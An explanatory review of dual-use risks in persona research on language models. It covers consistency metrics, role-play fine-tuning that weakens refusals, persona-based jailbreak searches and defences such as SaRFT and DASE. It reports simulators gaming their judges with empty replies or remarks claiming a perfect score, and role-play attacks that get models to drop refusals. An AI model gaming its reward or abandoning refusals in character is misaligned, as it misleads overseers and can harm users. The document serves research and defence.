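# Dual use in research on consistent personas for language models

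## What persona research does and why it can be misused

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its persona is the character, identity or set of traits it presents. A persona can come from an instruction at the start of a conversation, such as one to play a 34-year-old IT technician who attributes every success to luck. It can also come from training, as when developers train ordinary chat assistants to be patient, cheerful helpers.

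Persona research tries to make the characters that language models play believable and consistent. Most of its uses are harmless. Medical students practise breaking bad news to a simulated patient, game studios write dialogue for minor characters, and companies test customer-service systems on simulated customers before launch. But the same methods can also help a scammer keep up a false identity, and training a model to stay in character may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

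### Three lines of work

In one line of work, models play named characters, such as Sheldon Cooper from the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. *ArcANE* (2026), a benchmark, lists interactive fiction, computer-game characters, emotional companions and personalised assistants as uses for this kind of role-play. The aim is role fidelity, or how closely the output matches the character's knowledge, style and values. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) lists six tests, which between them score qualities such as knowledge of the character's world, manner of speech, personality and how well the model stays in character over a dialogue. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of the six, InCharacter, uses psychological interview questions and checks the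 model's answers against a reference profile of the character.

Another line of research studies persona consistency, or how well a model keeps to one persona over a conversation without contradicting it. The usual problem is persona drift, in which the character fades. *ArcANE* describes agents that slide into generic replies even though the text they are working from is intact. A questionnaire can miss this drift. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested seven models with three ways of writing the instructions. The models kept describing themselves in line with their personas throughout, but the outward signs of strong and moderate personas declined as the conversation went on. The same instructions should also produce the same persona in each new conversation. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated pupils with ADHD that trainee teachers might practise with, treats persistence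 within a conversation and reproducibility between conversations as separate requirements.

The remaining line of research is user simulation, in which a program plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can train or test another system. An early example, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), put 25 characters into a small game town resembling The Sims. Each character began as a paragraph of description. The program kept a written log of everything the character experienced, retrieved the recent, important and relevant entries, drew broader conclusions from them and used those to plan the character's day. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two game days, the characters passed on invitations, and guests arrived at the right time. Park and colleagues envisioned using such characters in games, to rehearse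 difficult conversations and to prototype social platforms.

Persona research has since taken on more purposes. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions testing AI agents, simulating patients for clinical training, simulating learners, and social science, where the model is often a synthetic respondent that answers a survey as if it were a particular person. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) generates varied and realistic customers in the hope of finding a support agent's faults before the public does. Tutoring systems similarly need examples of many kinds of student making many kinds of mistake. *StudentSim* (2026) covers 60 students in chess, English writing and mathematics, and scores their simulated counterparts on how closely they match the real student's behaviour and how they respond to teaching.

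Practice patients have the most clinical evidence of any use, and that evidence is mixed. In *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had 51 students and clinicians spend half an hour either talking with SOPHIE, an on-screen woman with incurable lung cancer, or reading about the same skills. Raters who did not know which training each participant had received scored conversations with human actors before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group improved by 0.09 more than the reading group. An earlier version of SOPHIE that left the dialogue entirely to a language model tended to drift off topic, so the designers fixed an outline of the reply for situations they could foresee and had the model supply the wording.

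The advantage is harder to find when AI patients are compared with ordinary teaching. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) followed 50 British medical students over a year. Twenty-two of them had access to a chatbot patient for the last three months, on top of the usual course, and their examination scores did not improve significantly more than those of the others. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation…* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI patient with human actors, who are still the standard, among 378 students. According to Wang and colleagues, the AI scored 0.36 points lower on the students' ratings of their own skills. The benefits to weigh against misuse of this work are therefore real, but for simulated patients, at least, they are still fairly small.

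### Why ordinary assistants make poor characters

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually put it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. The resulting model is a pleasant assistant but simulates patients poorly. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who are "cured" after a few turns of sympathy and become cheerful.

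Later work reports the same fault in stronger models. Zhou and colleagues had models play customers in 165 retail and airline tasks and compared them with people doing the same tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, both heavily trained as assistants, were among the models that behaved least like human customers. Part of the difficulty is that "consistency" has two meanings. Assistant training aims for one predictable voice whoever is asking, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out, but a user simulator needs many voices, each of them steady. A short list of traits is not enough to define a steady voice, because two runs from the same list can fill in the rest of the person differently.

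### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues set out to measure drift and then remove it through training. A second, larger model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) acts as judge. Its score $J(x, y)$ is $1$ if it classifies text $y$ as consistent with text $x$, and $0$ if it detects a contradiction. $P$ is the description of the persona, and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the lines the simulated person speaks.

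Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency ignores the description and looks for self-contradiction:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because of the minimum, a line scores 0 whether it contradicts one earlier line or three. The sum starts at the second line because the first has no earlier line to contradict.

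Question-and-answer consistency probes beliefs that the character may not have voiced. From the description the judge writes $K$ multiple-choice questions (five, in practice) with reference answers $a_k$. After each line the simulator answers all of them in character, giving answers $\hat{a}_{t,k}$:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

Suppose a simulated patient, described as an anxious woman from Ohio who avoids crowds, speaks ten lines. In line 2 she says that crowds frighten her. In line 4 she mentions growing up in Seattle, which contradicts the description but none of her earlier lines. In line 7 she looks forward to a packed music festival, which contradicts both the description and line 2. The other eight lines fit the description, so prompt-to-line consistency is 0.8. Of the nine lines that could contradict an earlier one, only line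 7 does, so line-to-line consistency is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the answer to the question about crowds is then wrong after each of the last four lines and every other answer is right, 46 of 50 answers match and the third score is 0.92.

The example also shows how a character can drift a long way and still keep a good line-to-line score. If the patient had kept talking about Seattle and festivals, her new lines would mostly have agreed with one another. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that this happened in their data, because for two of the models, line-to-line scores rose with the length of the conversation while prompt-to-line scores fell. They chose the prompt-to-line score for training.

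The judge is a reasonable substitute for a human rater, though human raters are not a very reliable standard. In the paper's tables, the judge agreed with human raters on about 80% of verdicts, and the raters agreed with one another on about 73% (the text gives somewhat lower figures for both). Some of the printed verdicts don't match the judge's written reasons. The instructions for prompt-to-line scoring tell the judge to answer YES when a line contradicts the persona. One simulated student scores 0.4 for a lesson on Greek myth, yet the judge's reasons find all five of the student's lines consistent with the persona. Three of those explanations still end in YES. If such errors were common, the lesson scores before training were too low, and part of the later improvement could be the model learning to write lines that don't confuse the judge.

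### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward for it, and training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. Developers who use simulated users normally keep the user fixed and train the assistant that talks to it. Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained the simulated human and kept the teacher, therapist or chat partner fixed.

At each turn the simulator receives its persona and the dialogue so far, and writes one line. The judge compares the line with the persona, and its verdict is the reward, so no person has to label anything. With the prompt-to-line measure, the reward for line $t$ is $J(P, r_t)$, the same term that the metric averages. After a batch of whole dialogues, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of lines whose reward was higher than expected, while limiting how far one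 update can move the model. The process then repeats with new dialogues.

The researchers generated conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 lines as data, using three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The conversations covered three tasks. In open-ended conversation, two invented strangers got to know each other. In the education task, a student with one of 27 preferred ways of learning took a lesson, and in the mental health task, a patient with one of 100 written conditions talked to a therapist. In earlier work, a tutor model in training had easily persuaded the simulated student to adopt a learning style that was simpler to teach, which earned the tutor its reward without any improvement in its teaching.

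This came to about 39,000 lines. The researchers then trained only Llama. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Here, the model learned to predict the next line of the stored dialogues. They then trained it with PPO. For comparison, they also tried Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from stored lines marked as good or bad without generating new ones. The table gives average prompt-to-line scores in new conversations.

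| Task | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO | Gain from PPO over the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Education (student) | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Mental health (patient) | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The percentages are relative to the starting score. The change looks bigger when measured by the share of lines the judge marked as out of character, which fell from 38% to 2% in open conversation, from 18% to under 1% in lessons, and from 34% to 10% in therapy.

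Reinforcement learning does not account for all of these gains. In open conversation, copying the stored dialogues was enough. That may be because Mistral, which supplied some of them, already scored 0.955 there. But Mistral also beat Llama as a patient, and copying made Llama's patient worse, so the explanation is incomplete. The gains from reinforcement learning came in the patient role. Before training, the patient's score fell from 0.738 in ten-line conversations to 0.571 in sixty-line ones; after PPO, it fell from 0.953 to 0.877.

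Large models still had trouble playing patients. In a sample of 30 conversations, the untrained Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 0.639 as a patient and Qwen3 with 32 billion scored 0.459, although both scored above 0.97 in open conversation. Large models can evidently keep to a persona, but they have more difficulty consistently portraying misery with a kind therapist, which fits the idea that the assistant's cheerful manner is the obstacle.

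### What a high score leaves out

The same judge supplied the reward and marked the final test, so the model could have learned to score well in ways that a person would find useless. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *PICON*. They asked eight kinds of persona agent and 63 real people 50 questions per session, many of which built on the previous answer. The model from Abdulhai and colleagues avoided contradicting itself 96% of the time, slightly better than the people's 94%. But it gave a substantive answer to only 20% of the questions, compared with 86% for the people. Many of its replies were unrelated to the question.

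This failure is unsurprising given the scoring method. The judge for the prompt-to-line measure sees each line without the question that came before it, so a line that suits the persona but ignores the question gets full marks. In one conversation that Abdulhai and colleagues print with a perfect score, two people mostly keep praising the power of food to bridge cultural gaps. *PICON* is a hard test for their model, because an interview about one's employer and family differs from the therapy and lessons on which they trained it. Still, an agent that dodges four questions in five is a poor practice patient, and it would not fool a suspicious stranger for long. A high consistency score can therefore overstate both how useful and how dangerous a persona is.

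Other groups have had similar problems. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded models for making few detectable mistakes, the models' replies shrank to phrases like "I'm fine", which contain nothing to get wrong. In another task, the models inserted remarks into the dialogue claiming that the relationship deserved a perfect score. Detectors and revised rewards largely stopped both behaviors.

A simulated person can be perfectly consistent and still be unrealistic, because real people change their minds, patients recover, and students are supposed to learn. Abdulhai and colleagues accept that their measure may penalize justified changes of this kind. Zhang and colleagues caution that a stable name, job and set of stated facts does not show that deeper traits are stable. In their test, the simulated person fills in a personality questionnaire once and then responds to situations, and the responses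 are compared with the questionnaire answers. The test checks coherence, and they do not offer it as proof that the simulation resembles a real person.

The most important omission for misuse is that $J(P, r_t)$, which compares a line with a persona, contains no term for harm. A model is rewarded for keeping a patient persona anxious, and it would be rewarded in the same way for keeping a con artist persona dishonest. Abdulhai and colleagues write that "consistency alone is not a proxy for ethical or beneficial behavior".

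They also present the method as a way to steer a model away from the defaults left by human-feedback training, including its cheerful, helpful manner. Developers also use human feedback to make models harmless, so removing the cheerfulness might also weaken refusals. The researchers found that their model still followed general instructions about as well as before (it won 22.5% of comparisons on a standard test, against 22.9% for the original), but they report no test of whether it still refused harmful requests.

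### Dual use and three routes to misuse

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The idea has a long history in nuclear and life science, but it has proved hard to define for language technology. In a survey for *Thorny Roses* (2023), researchers read a draft definition that covered any task someone could intentionally use for a harmful purpose other than its main one. While 56% agreed with the definition, most found it too vague, and some asked what "task" and "harmful" meant.

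Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give the example of a simulated crowd at a large event. Emergency planners could use the simulation to find a blocked exit before anyone gets hurt, and an attacker could use the same simulation to find where an attack would do the most damage. Luo and colleagues also distinguish misuse from honest error. A simulated patient who gives students a false picture of depression does harm even though everyone involved means well. A more faithful simulation would help in that case, but it may make misuse worse.

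Persona research can feed misuse by three routes, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different evidence.

The most direct risk comes from the capability itself. Someone running a false identity needs what a simulation designer needs: a character who remembers her life story, stays angry or sad, and does not slip into an assistant's stock phrases. In work by Zhou and colleagues, the first stage of training shortened replies to the length people write and made openers such as "I'd be happy to" less than half as common. These changes make a simulated customer more realistic, but they also weaken some of the clues by which a reader might notice a machine. Zhou and colleagues name impersonation, manipulative dialogue at scale and fake research participants as possible misuses, and Park and colleagues had warned about deepfakes and tailored persuasion in 2023. A model that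 stays in character under pressure also creates a difficulty for the company running it. *Deep Persona* (2026) presents a framework for agents that stay in character even under adversarial conditions, and acknowledges that this goal may conflict with safety requirements when a conversation turns harmful or aggressive.

Misusing knowledge of a weakness, by contrast, may require no new model. If a paper shows that some kind of character makes a commercial model more compliant, a reader can prompt the existing product to play that character. This is a role-play attack, which tries to get prohibited output by having the model adopt a persona. The developer can use the same paper to repair the fault, so the outcome depends a good deal on who acts first. Detection methods can also be misused. The chained questions in *PICON* can help expose an artificial person, but the maker of one can also use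 them to find contradictions to train away.

Some papers also release data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which save readers varying amounts of work. Abdulhai and colleagues released their code and synthetic data. With a handful of data-centre chips, they took two to three days to generate and score the dialogues for a task and about ten hours for the PPO run, so not having the release would probably delay a competent imitator by weeks rather than years. The *OdysSim* release saves more work because it includes a corpus of 21.4 million interactions assembled from 62 public sources and a finished model of 8 billion parameters that someone with no experience of training models could run.

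One project can open more than one of these routes, but evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. An experiment in which people mistake a persona for a human being is evidence about the capability, but it does not show whether publishing the training code made such personas more common, since an impostor may need only an ordinary commercial model and a well-written prompt. A measured drop in refusals after role-play training shows a weakness in the models tested, but whether attackers learned anything from it depends on what they already knew. Assessing released weights and data requires finding out how much time, money or skill they saved someone who went on to do harm, which a laboratory experiment on the model alone cannot establish.

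## Experiments on models: does better role-play weaken refusals?

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to stay in character but did not report whether it still refused harmful requests. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beware of Your Po!* after a different kind of character training, which teaches models to imitate named figures from films, novels and real life. The trained models refused less often, and much less often when playing villains. However, in other experiments, some methods have improved both role-play and refusals, and training models to refuse also seems to make them worse at playing bad people.

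### One model, ninety-five characters

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Each copy was trained on one of 95 English-language characters from RoleBench, a dataset of questions with reference answers. They measured role-play by how closely a copy's answers matched the reference answers. To measure safety, they gave each copy the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply explicitly rejected the request.

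The average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The original model failed to refuse about 8 of the 520 requests, and the average character failed to refuse about 131.

The averages hide large differences between characters. Among ten examined more closely, the copy trained as Queen Catherine, a shrewd but compassionate ruler, still refused 94.0% of harmful requests, and the copy trained as Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, and the film murderer Freddy Krueger refused 23.5%. Ten characters are too few to support a general rule about villains, and the researchers admit that they sorted characters into positive, negative and complex partly by subjective judgment. But the copies all began as the same model, so a spread of about 70 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

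Role-playing a good-natured character can also weaken refusals. The Po in the paper's title is the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, and in the opening example the model uses his playful tone to justify a harmful answer.

### The same training on three models

The researchers then added two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, and trained ten characters on each of the three. They also added five jailbreak attacks and two sets of plain harmful requests. The table gives averages before and after ordinary fine-tuning of all of each model's weights.

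| Model | Role-play score | Refusal of plain harmful requests | Refusal under jailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.50 → 26.62 | 95.06% → 72.97% | 78.80% → 46.10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.84 → 26.44 | 94.31% → 81.31% | 45.60% → 47.34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.91 → 28.58 | 98.10% → 91.44% | 30.40% → 35.94% |

All three models refused fewer plain requests. Gemma's role-play score rose most and its refusals fell least, while Llama's score rose least and its refusals fell most. This order is the reverse of what a simple trade-off between role-play and safety would produce.

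Resistance to jailbreaks fell only in Llama. The small rises in Qwen and Gemma depend on two of the five attacks, which hide a harmful request in a cipher or in computer code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training damaged the models' ability to decode such requests, which is protection of a sort, though it would disappear in a model that kept its skills. Without those two attacks, the average over the other three falls in every model: from 96.7% to 46.6% in Llama, from 75.7% to 69.9% in Qwen and from 42.3% to 30.5% in Gemma. (Gemma's printed average for all five attacks after training, 35.94%, is also 2 points higher than its five separate results imply.)

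One of the five is a role-play attack, which tells the model to act as an amoral adviser. After training, Llama's refusal rate on this attack fell from 100% to 53% and Qwen's fell from 92% to 68%. Gemma's rate had little room to fall, since it was only 6% before training, and it was 7.5% after.

The training method also matters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With LoRA, Llama scored 27.62 on role-play, a point higher than with full fine-tuning, and it refused more often, at 83.32% for plain requests and 73.26% under attack. Gemma also scored higher on role-play with LoRA but refused less often than after full fine-tuning, at 85.69% for plain requests and 25.96% under attack, so these figures show no fixed trade-off between role-play and safety.

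### How much of the loss comes from the role?

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals whatever the subject of the training data. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them* describes earlier work by researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM, whose title includes the claim that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". In *Accidental Misalignment*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) warn that training on an ordinary specialised dataset can introduce vulnerabilities, and look for the causes in the wording, meaning and toxicity of the data.

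Zhao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on an equal amount of text without characters, so some of the average loss of refusals might also have occurred if they had trained Llama on unrelated text, such as cookery questions. The differences between characters are better evidence that content matters. The copy of Llama trained to play Queen Catherine kept nearly all its refusals, so in-character training does not by itself seriously weaken them, but the copy trained in the same way to play Krueger lost about three quarters of its refusals.

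Two explanations for the Krueger result still remain. The model may have taken on the outlook of a murderer, for whom refusing would be out of character. Or the training answers may have been more violent and abusive, and this toxicity weakened its refusals without the model adopting any role. When the researchers read Gaston's training data, they found that the examples their method had marked as risky were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest, which fits either explanation.

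Role-play can weaken refusals even when the persona is not a villain. For *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) collected 63,577 messages, nearly all from a Reddit forum about being drunk, and made five language models write in the same style. They tried a plain instruction, fine-tuning on the messages, and reinforcement learning that rewarded text a classifier judged drunken. The models became easier to jailbreak and more likely to disclose private information they had received in confidence.

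A drunk person need not be malicious, so a character's bad values cannot be the only thing that weakens refusals. In the university's announcement, *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*, Mackey-Laws (2026) attributes the effect to fine-tuning on drunken text. To be sure that the drunkenness was responsible, researchers would want to compare models trained on the same number of sober messages. But Shetty and colleagues report that safety suffered consistently across their methods, one of which was an instruction that changes no weights, so damage from fine-tuning is unlikely to be the only cause.

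A model can raise its role-play score by learning the usual length of the answers and a few stock phrases. Zhao and colleagues used Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, with gaps allowed, in both the model's answer and the reference answer. The reported score is also an average of two numbers, only one of which concerns the character's own knowledge and memories. The other measures overlap with plain answers to general instructions, written without role-play. The researchers left out RoleBench's measure of speaking style because each copy had only one character to play.

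So the rise from 19.62 to 27.32 shows that the answers came to resemble the dataset more closely, but not that a listener would find the model's Hawking more convincing after training. The experiment supports the claim that training on role-play data weakens refusals, at least in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Testing whether playing a role *better* weakens them would require a better measure of role-play.

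### Fewer refusals, but how much more harm?

GPT-4o was asked to judge whether a reply explicitly rejected the request, not whether it was dangerous. One test question asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink. The copy trained as Gaston laughed and boasted about his own drinking, a tasteless reply that would not count as a refusal but taught the user nothing. The original model warned that bleach can kill and that a victim needs medical help at once, which was not really a refusal either. In other cases, assistance did replace a refusal. When asked about making ammunition for a home-printed gun, the copy trained as Hawking discussed suitable materials, though only vaguely.

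Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, show how far refusals and harm can come apart. They used an automated search to find persona descriptions that made commercial models refuse less often. With the best one in place, GPT-4o-mini's refusals on AdvBench fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the share of replies with harmful content rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. On a second benchmark that share rose from 22.5% to 28.8%. The model had mostly stopped saying no and talked around the request instead. (GPT-4o-mini also judged which replies were harmful, so it was marking its own work.)

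The lost refusals still mattered, because harmful answers became much more common when the researchers added the persona to other attacks. One existing attack succeeded 48% of the time on AdvBench by itself and 68% of the time with the persona. Refusal is one of several protections, and removing it may have little effect until another one fails too.

The search began with 35 character descriptions from InCharacter, which tests role fidelity through personality interviews, so material made to measure role-play quality did end up in an attack. But the benchmark contributed little, because Zhang and colleagues first stripped out the names and life stories, and summaries of famous characters are easy to find elsewhere. Some of the original descriptions already lowered refusals in GPT-4o-mini, but they had little effect on GPT-4o until the search had altered them. Zhang and colleagues also recount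 that Shah and colleagues had already attached 15 ready-made personas to attack prompts in 2023 and found that some of them raised the success rate.

### Repairing a trained character

Zhao and colleagues also propose a fix, SaRFT (safety-aware role-play fine-tuning). It finds the training examples most likely to weaken safety and discourages the model from changing its behaviour on them.

To find those examples, the method compares three versions of the original model. The reference version has no special instructions, and $P_{\text{plain}}(y)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to a training question. A second version, with probability $P_{\text{char}}(y)$, receives a description of the character. A third, with probability $P_{\text{bad}}(y)$, receives the same description along with instructions to ignore moral and legal limits. For each answer in the training data, the method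 computes two log-ratios, each of which is the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$a = \log P_{\text{char}}(y) - \log P_{\text{plain}}(y), \qquad b = \log P_{\text{bad}}(y) - \log P_{\text{plain}}(y)$$

Here $a$ is how much more likely the answer becomes when the model plays the character, and $b$ is how much more likely it becomes when the character has no scruples. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the example goes into a risky set.

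Suppose the reference model gives an answer a log-probability of −60, the in-character version −50 and the unscrupulous version −47. The log-ratios are 10 and 13, so the answer is risky. If the unscrupulous version had given it −52, the second ratio would be 8 and the answer would pass. Both log-ratios subtract the reference model's log-probability, so it cancels, and the rule only compares how likely the two instructed versions are to give the answer.

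The model then trains on all the examples, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour on the risky ones:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{risky}} P_{\text{new}}(y)\,\bigl[\log P_{\text{new}}(y) - \log P_{\text{plain}}(y)\bigr]$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, which falls as the model learns to give the dataset's answers. The sum is over the risky examples and grows as the model in training, $P_{\text{new}}$, diverges from the original, $P_{\text{plain}}$. The researchers chose $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, separately for each character and model. Risky examples stay in the training data, so the model can still learn Gaston's manner from them, but moving far from the original model raises the loss.

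The method adapts its selection to each character without anyone labelling the data. It marked about 41% of Gaston's examples and 40% of Krueger's as risky, compared with 27% of Queen Catherine's and 20% of Hawking's.

In Llama, SaRFT raised refusals of plain requests back up from 72.97% to 87.08%, while the role-play score was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning (26.91 against 26.62). Refusals rose to 91.98% in Qwen and 95.15% in Gemma. None of the three models quite returned to its original refusal rate.

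When the researchers applied the same penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama still refused 82.86% of plain requests. About 10 of the 14 recovered points therefore came from keeping the model close to its starting point on any part of the data, rather than from choosing the right examples. The choice of examples mattered more against jailbreaks. Random selection left resistance at 46.42%, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, while SaRFT raised it to 62.48%.

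### Refusing in character

SaRFT requires access to a model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, leave the model as it is and change what it reads before it answers. They call the method DASE, for dual-cycle adversarial self-evolution. It rates each reply by multiplying a safety score, $S$, by a consistency score, $C$:

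$$J = S \times C$$

The consistency score depends on how well the reply fits reference examples of the character's behaviour. Because this score is multiplied by the safety score, a high score on one cannot make up for failure on the other. A stock refusal that is perfectly safe (1.0) but barely in character (0.2) gets 0.2 overall, while a reply rated 0.7 for each gets 0.49. In practice, a judge model passes a reply only if it meets a threshold for both safety and consistency.

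The method uses repeated trials in which one model writes questions designed to lure a particular character into a harmful or out-of-character reply, and a second model answers as that character. Each time the second model fails, the method adds to a written store of general safety rules, rules about how this character should decline, and corrected replies as examples. When the second model succeeds, the first revises its approach. Before each new answer, the second model receives the relevant rules and examples.

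The table shows how two commercial-scale models fared with and without DASE.

| Model | Role-play score | Refusal of plain harmful requests | Refusal of coded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.36 → 35.60 | 97.16% → 97.84% | 79.55% → 84.00% |
| Kimi K2 | 24.61 → 35.42 | 96.13% → 97.40% | 62.50% → 78.33% |

All the measures improved together, which would not happen if there were a fixed trade-off between role-play and refusals. Refusals of plain requests had little room to rise, so the last column is more informative.

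The most useful evidence on the trade-off comes from tests of Kimi K2 with parts of the system removed. Without the store of example replies, the model scored 26.51 on role-play and refused 75.18% of coded attacks. With the examples, it scored 35.42 and refused 78.33%, so role-play improved by nearly 9 points without a drop in refusals. Removing the attacking model barely changed the role-play score, at 35.00, but lowered refusals to 66.08%. The role-play gain came mainly from the examples, and much of the safety gain came from practice against attacks, so better role-play need not weaken refusals.

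The size of the role-play gain is less certain, because the score is again RoleBench's measure of word overlap. The judge also had the reference answers when it assessed replies to the dataset's own questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from examples that taught the models RoleBench's phrasing.

Liao and colleagues list a persona-based attack, the kind most relevant here, among their safety tests, but the results table covers only the two attacks that disguise a request in a cipher or code. A separate test comes closer to measuring this, using 100 questions that the attacking model wrote with particular characters in mind after 1,000 rounds of practice. The undefended model refused 62% of them, and the defended one refused 76%, which still let about a quarter through.

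In the paper's main illustration, a user asks two characters for an undetectable poison. D'Artagnan, the musketeer, calls poison a coward's weapon. Krueger calls the request pathetic and declines to give a chemistry lesson. Both replies withhold the recipe, and both suit the character better than a standard apology would. But Krueger also tells the user to use claws instead, so a villain's refusal can pass the test and still encourage violence.

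### A safe character as a defence

Training on a decent person might strengthen refusals if training on a murderer weakens them. Pang, Hao and colleagues tested this idea in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (October 2026). They had a large model invent a character who was honest, kind and competent at almost any task, then answer hundreds of questions from personality tests and a survey of social values as that character would. To keep the trained models from just learning to fill in questionnaires, they rewrote the items as everyday situations. For example, an item about making friends easily became a question about attending a party in a new neighbourhood. They added 240 in-character refusals of harmful requests and fine-tuned several small models on the collection.

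They also added the kind of comparison that the 95-character experiment lacked. They trained a second set of models on the same 240 harmful requests, with ordinary refusals, and on enough ordinary conversation to make the total length equal.

Four of the models were base models, which have not had the usual training as assistants. Across five tests, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded an average of 15.31% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 8.69% after training on the safe character. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 7.68% and 1.76%. LRC-4B improved slightly, and Qwen2.5 3B did not improve. The difference was greater against an attack that forces the model past its usual opening words of refusal. This attack succeeded against Llama 42.64% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 16.54% after training on the safe character, which suggests the character affected more than the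 first few words of a reply.

The safe character also made models less likely to refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Llama with the safe character fully answered 54% of them, compared with 30% for the version with ordinary refusal training. Much of this improvement seems to come from the everyday situations. Without them, the safe-character models resisted standard attacks better but refused many more harmless questions.

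On two models already trained as assistants, training in the safe character did worse than ordinary refusal training in the standard tests. It also made one of them, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, more vulnerable to the forced-opening attack than it was without extra training (28.58% against 22.50%). Commercial assistants have all had safety training, so the method looks more promising for making new assistants than for fixing existing ones.

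A firmly held character can also protect against attacks. *RoleBreak* (2024) treats lapses of character as a weakness that attackers can exploit. If so, better consistency would give them less to exploit. The results of Pang and colleagues are consistent with this. Instructing LRC-4B to be the safe character lowered the average success rate of attacks from 37.19% to 33.03%, while training the character into the model lowered it to 18.83%. But consistency protects only if the character, unlike Krueger, would refuse harmful requests.

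### Why aligned models make poor villains

The influence also runs the other way. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked whether safety training spoils fictional villains. They assembled 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had leading models of 2025 act them out in scenes. A judge model listed each lapse from the character's traits and gave it a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

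$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where $D$ is the total of the deductions, $D_m$ the largest single one and $T$ the number of times the character speaks. Two lapses of 4 points each over ten turns would give 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.1. The last term compensates longer performances for having more chances to go wrong.

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. General ability did not predict how well a model played villains. GLM-4.6, which ranked tenth on a popular chatbot leaderboard, played them best, while Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked near the top of that leaderboard, came 16th of 18.

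The role-play often lacked subtlety. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to charm her way into the tower of a suspicious demon king. GLM-4.6 wrote a contest of smiles and hints. Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode had the queen call the king a fool, and he flew into a rage and threatened to send her back in pieces. Yi and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on open aggression because safety training punishes it less heavily than deceit.

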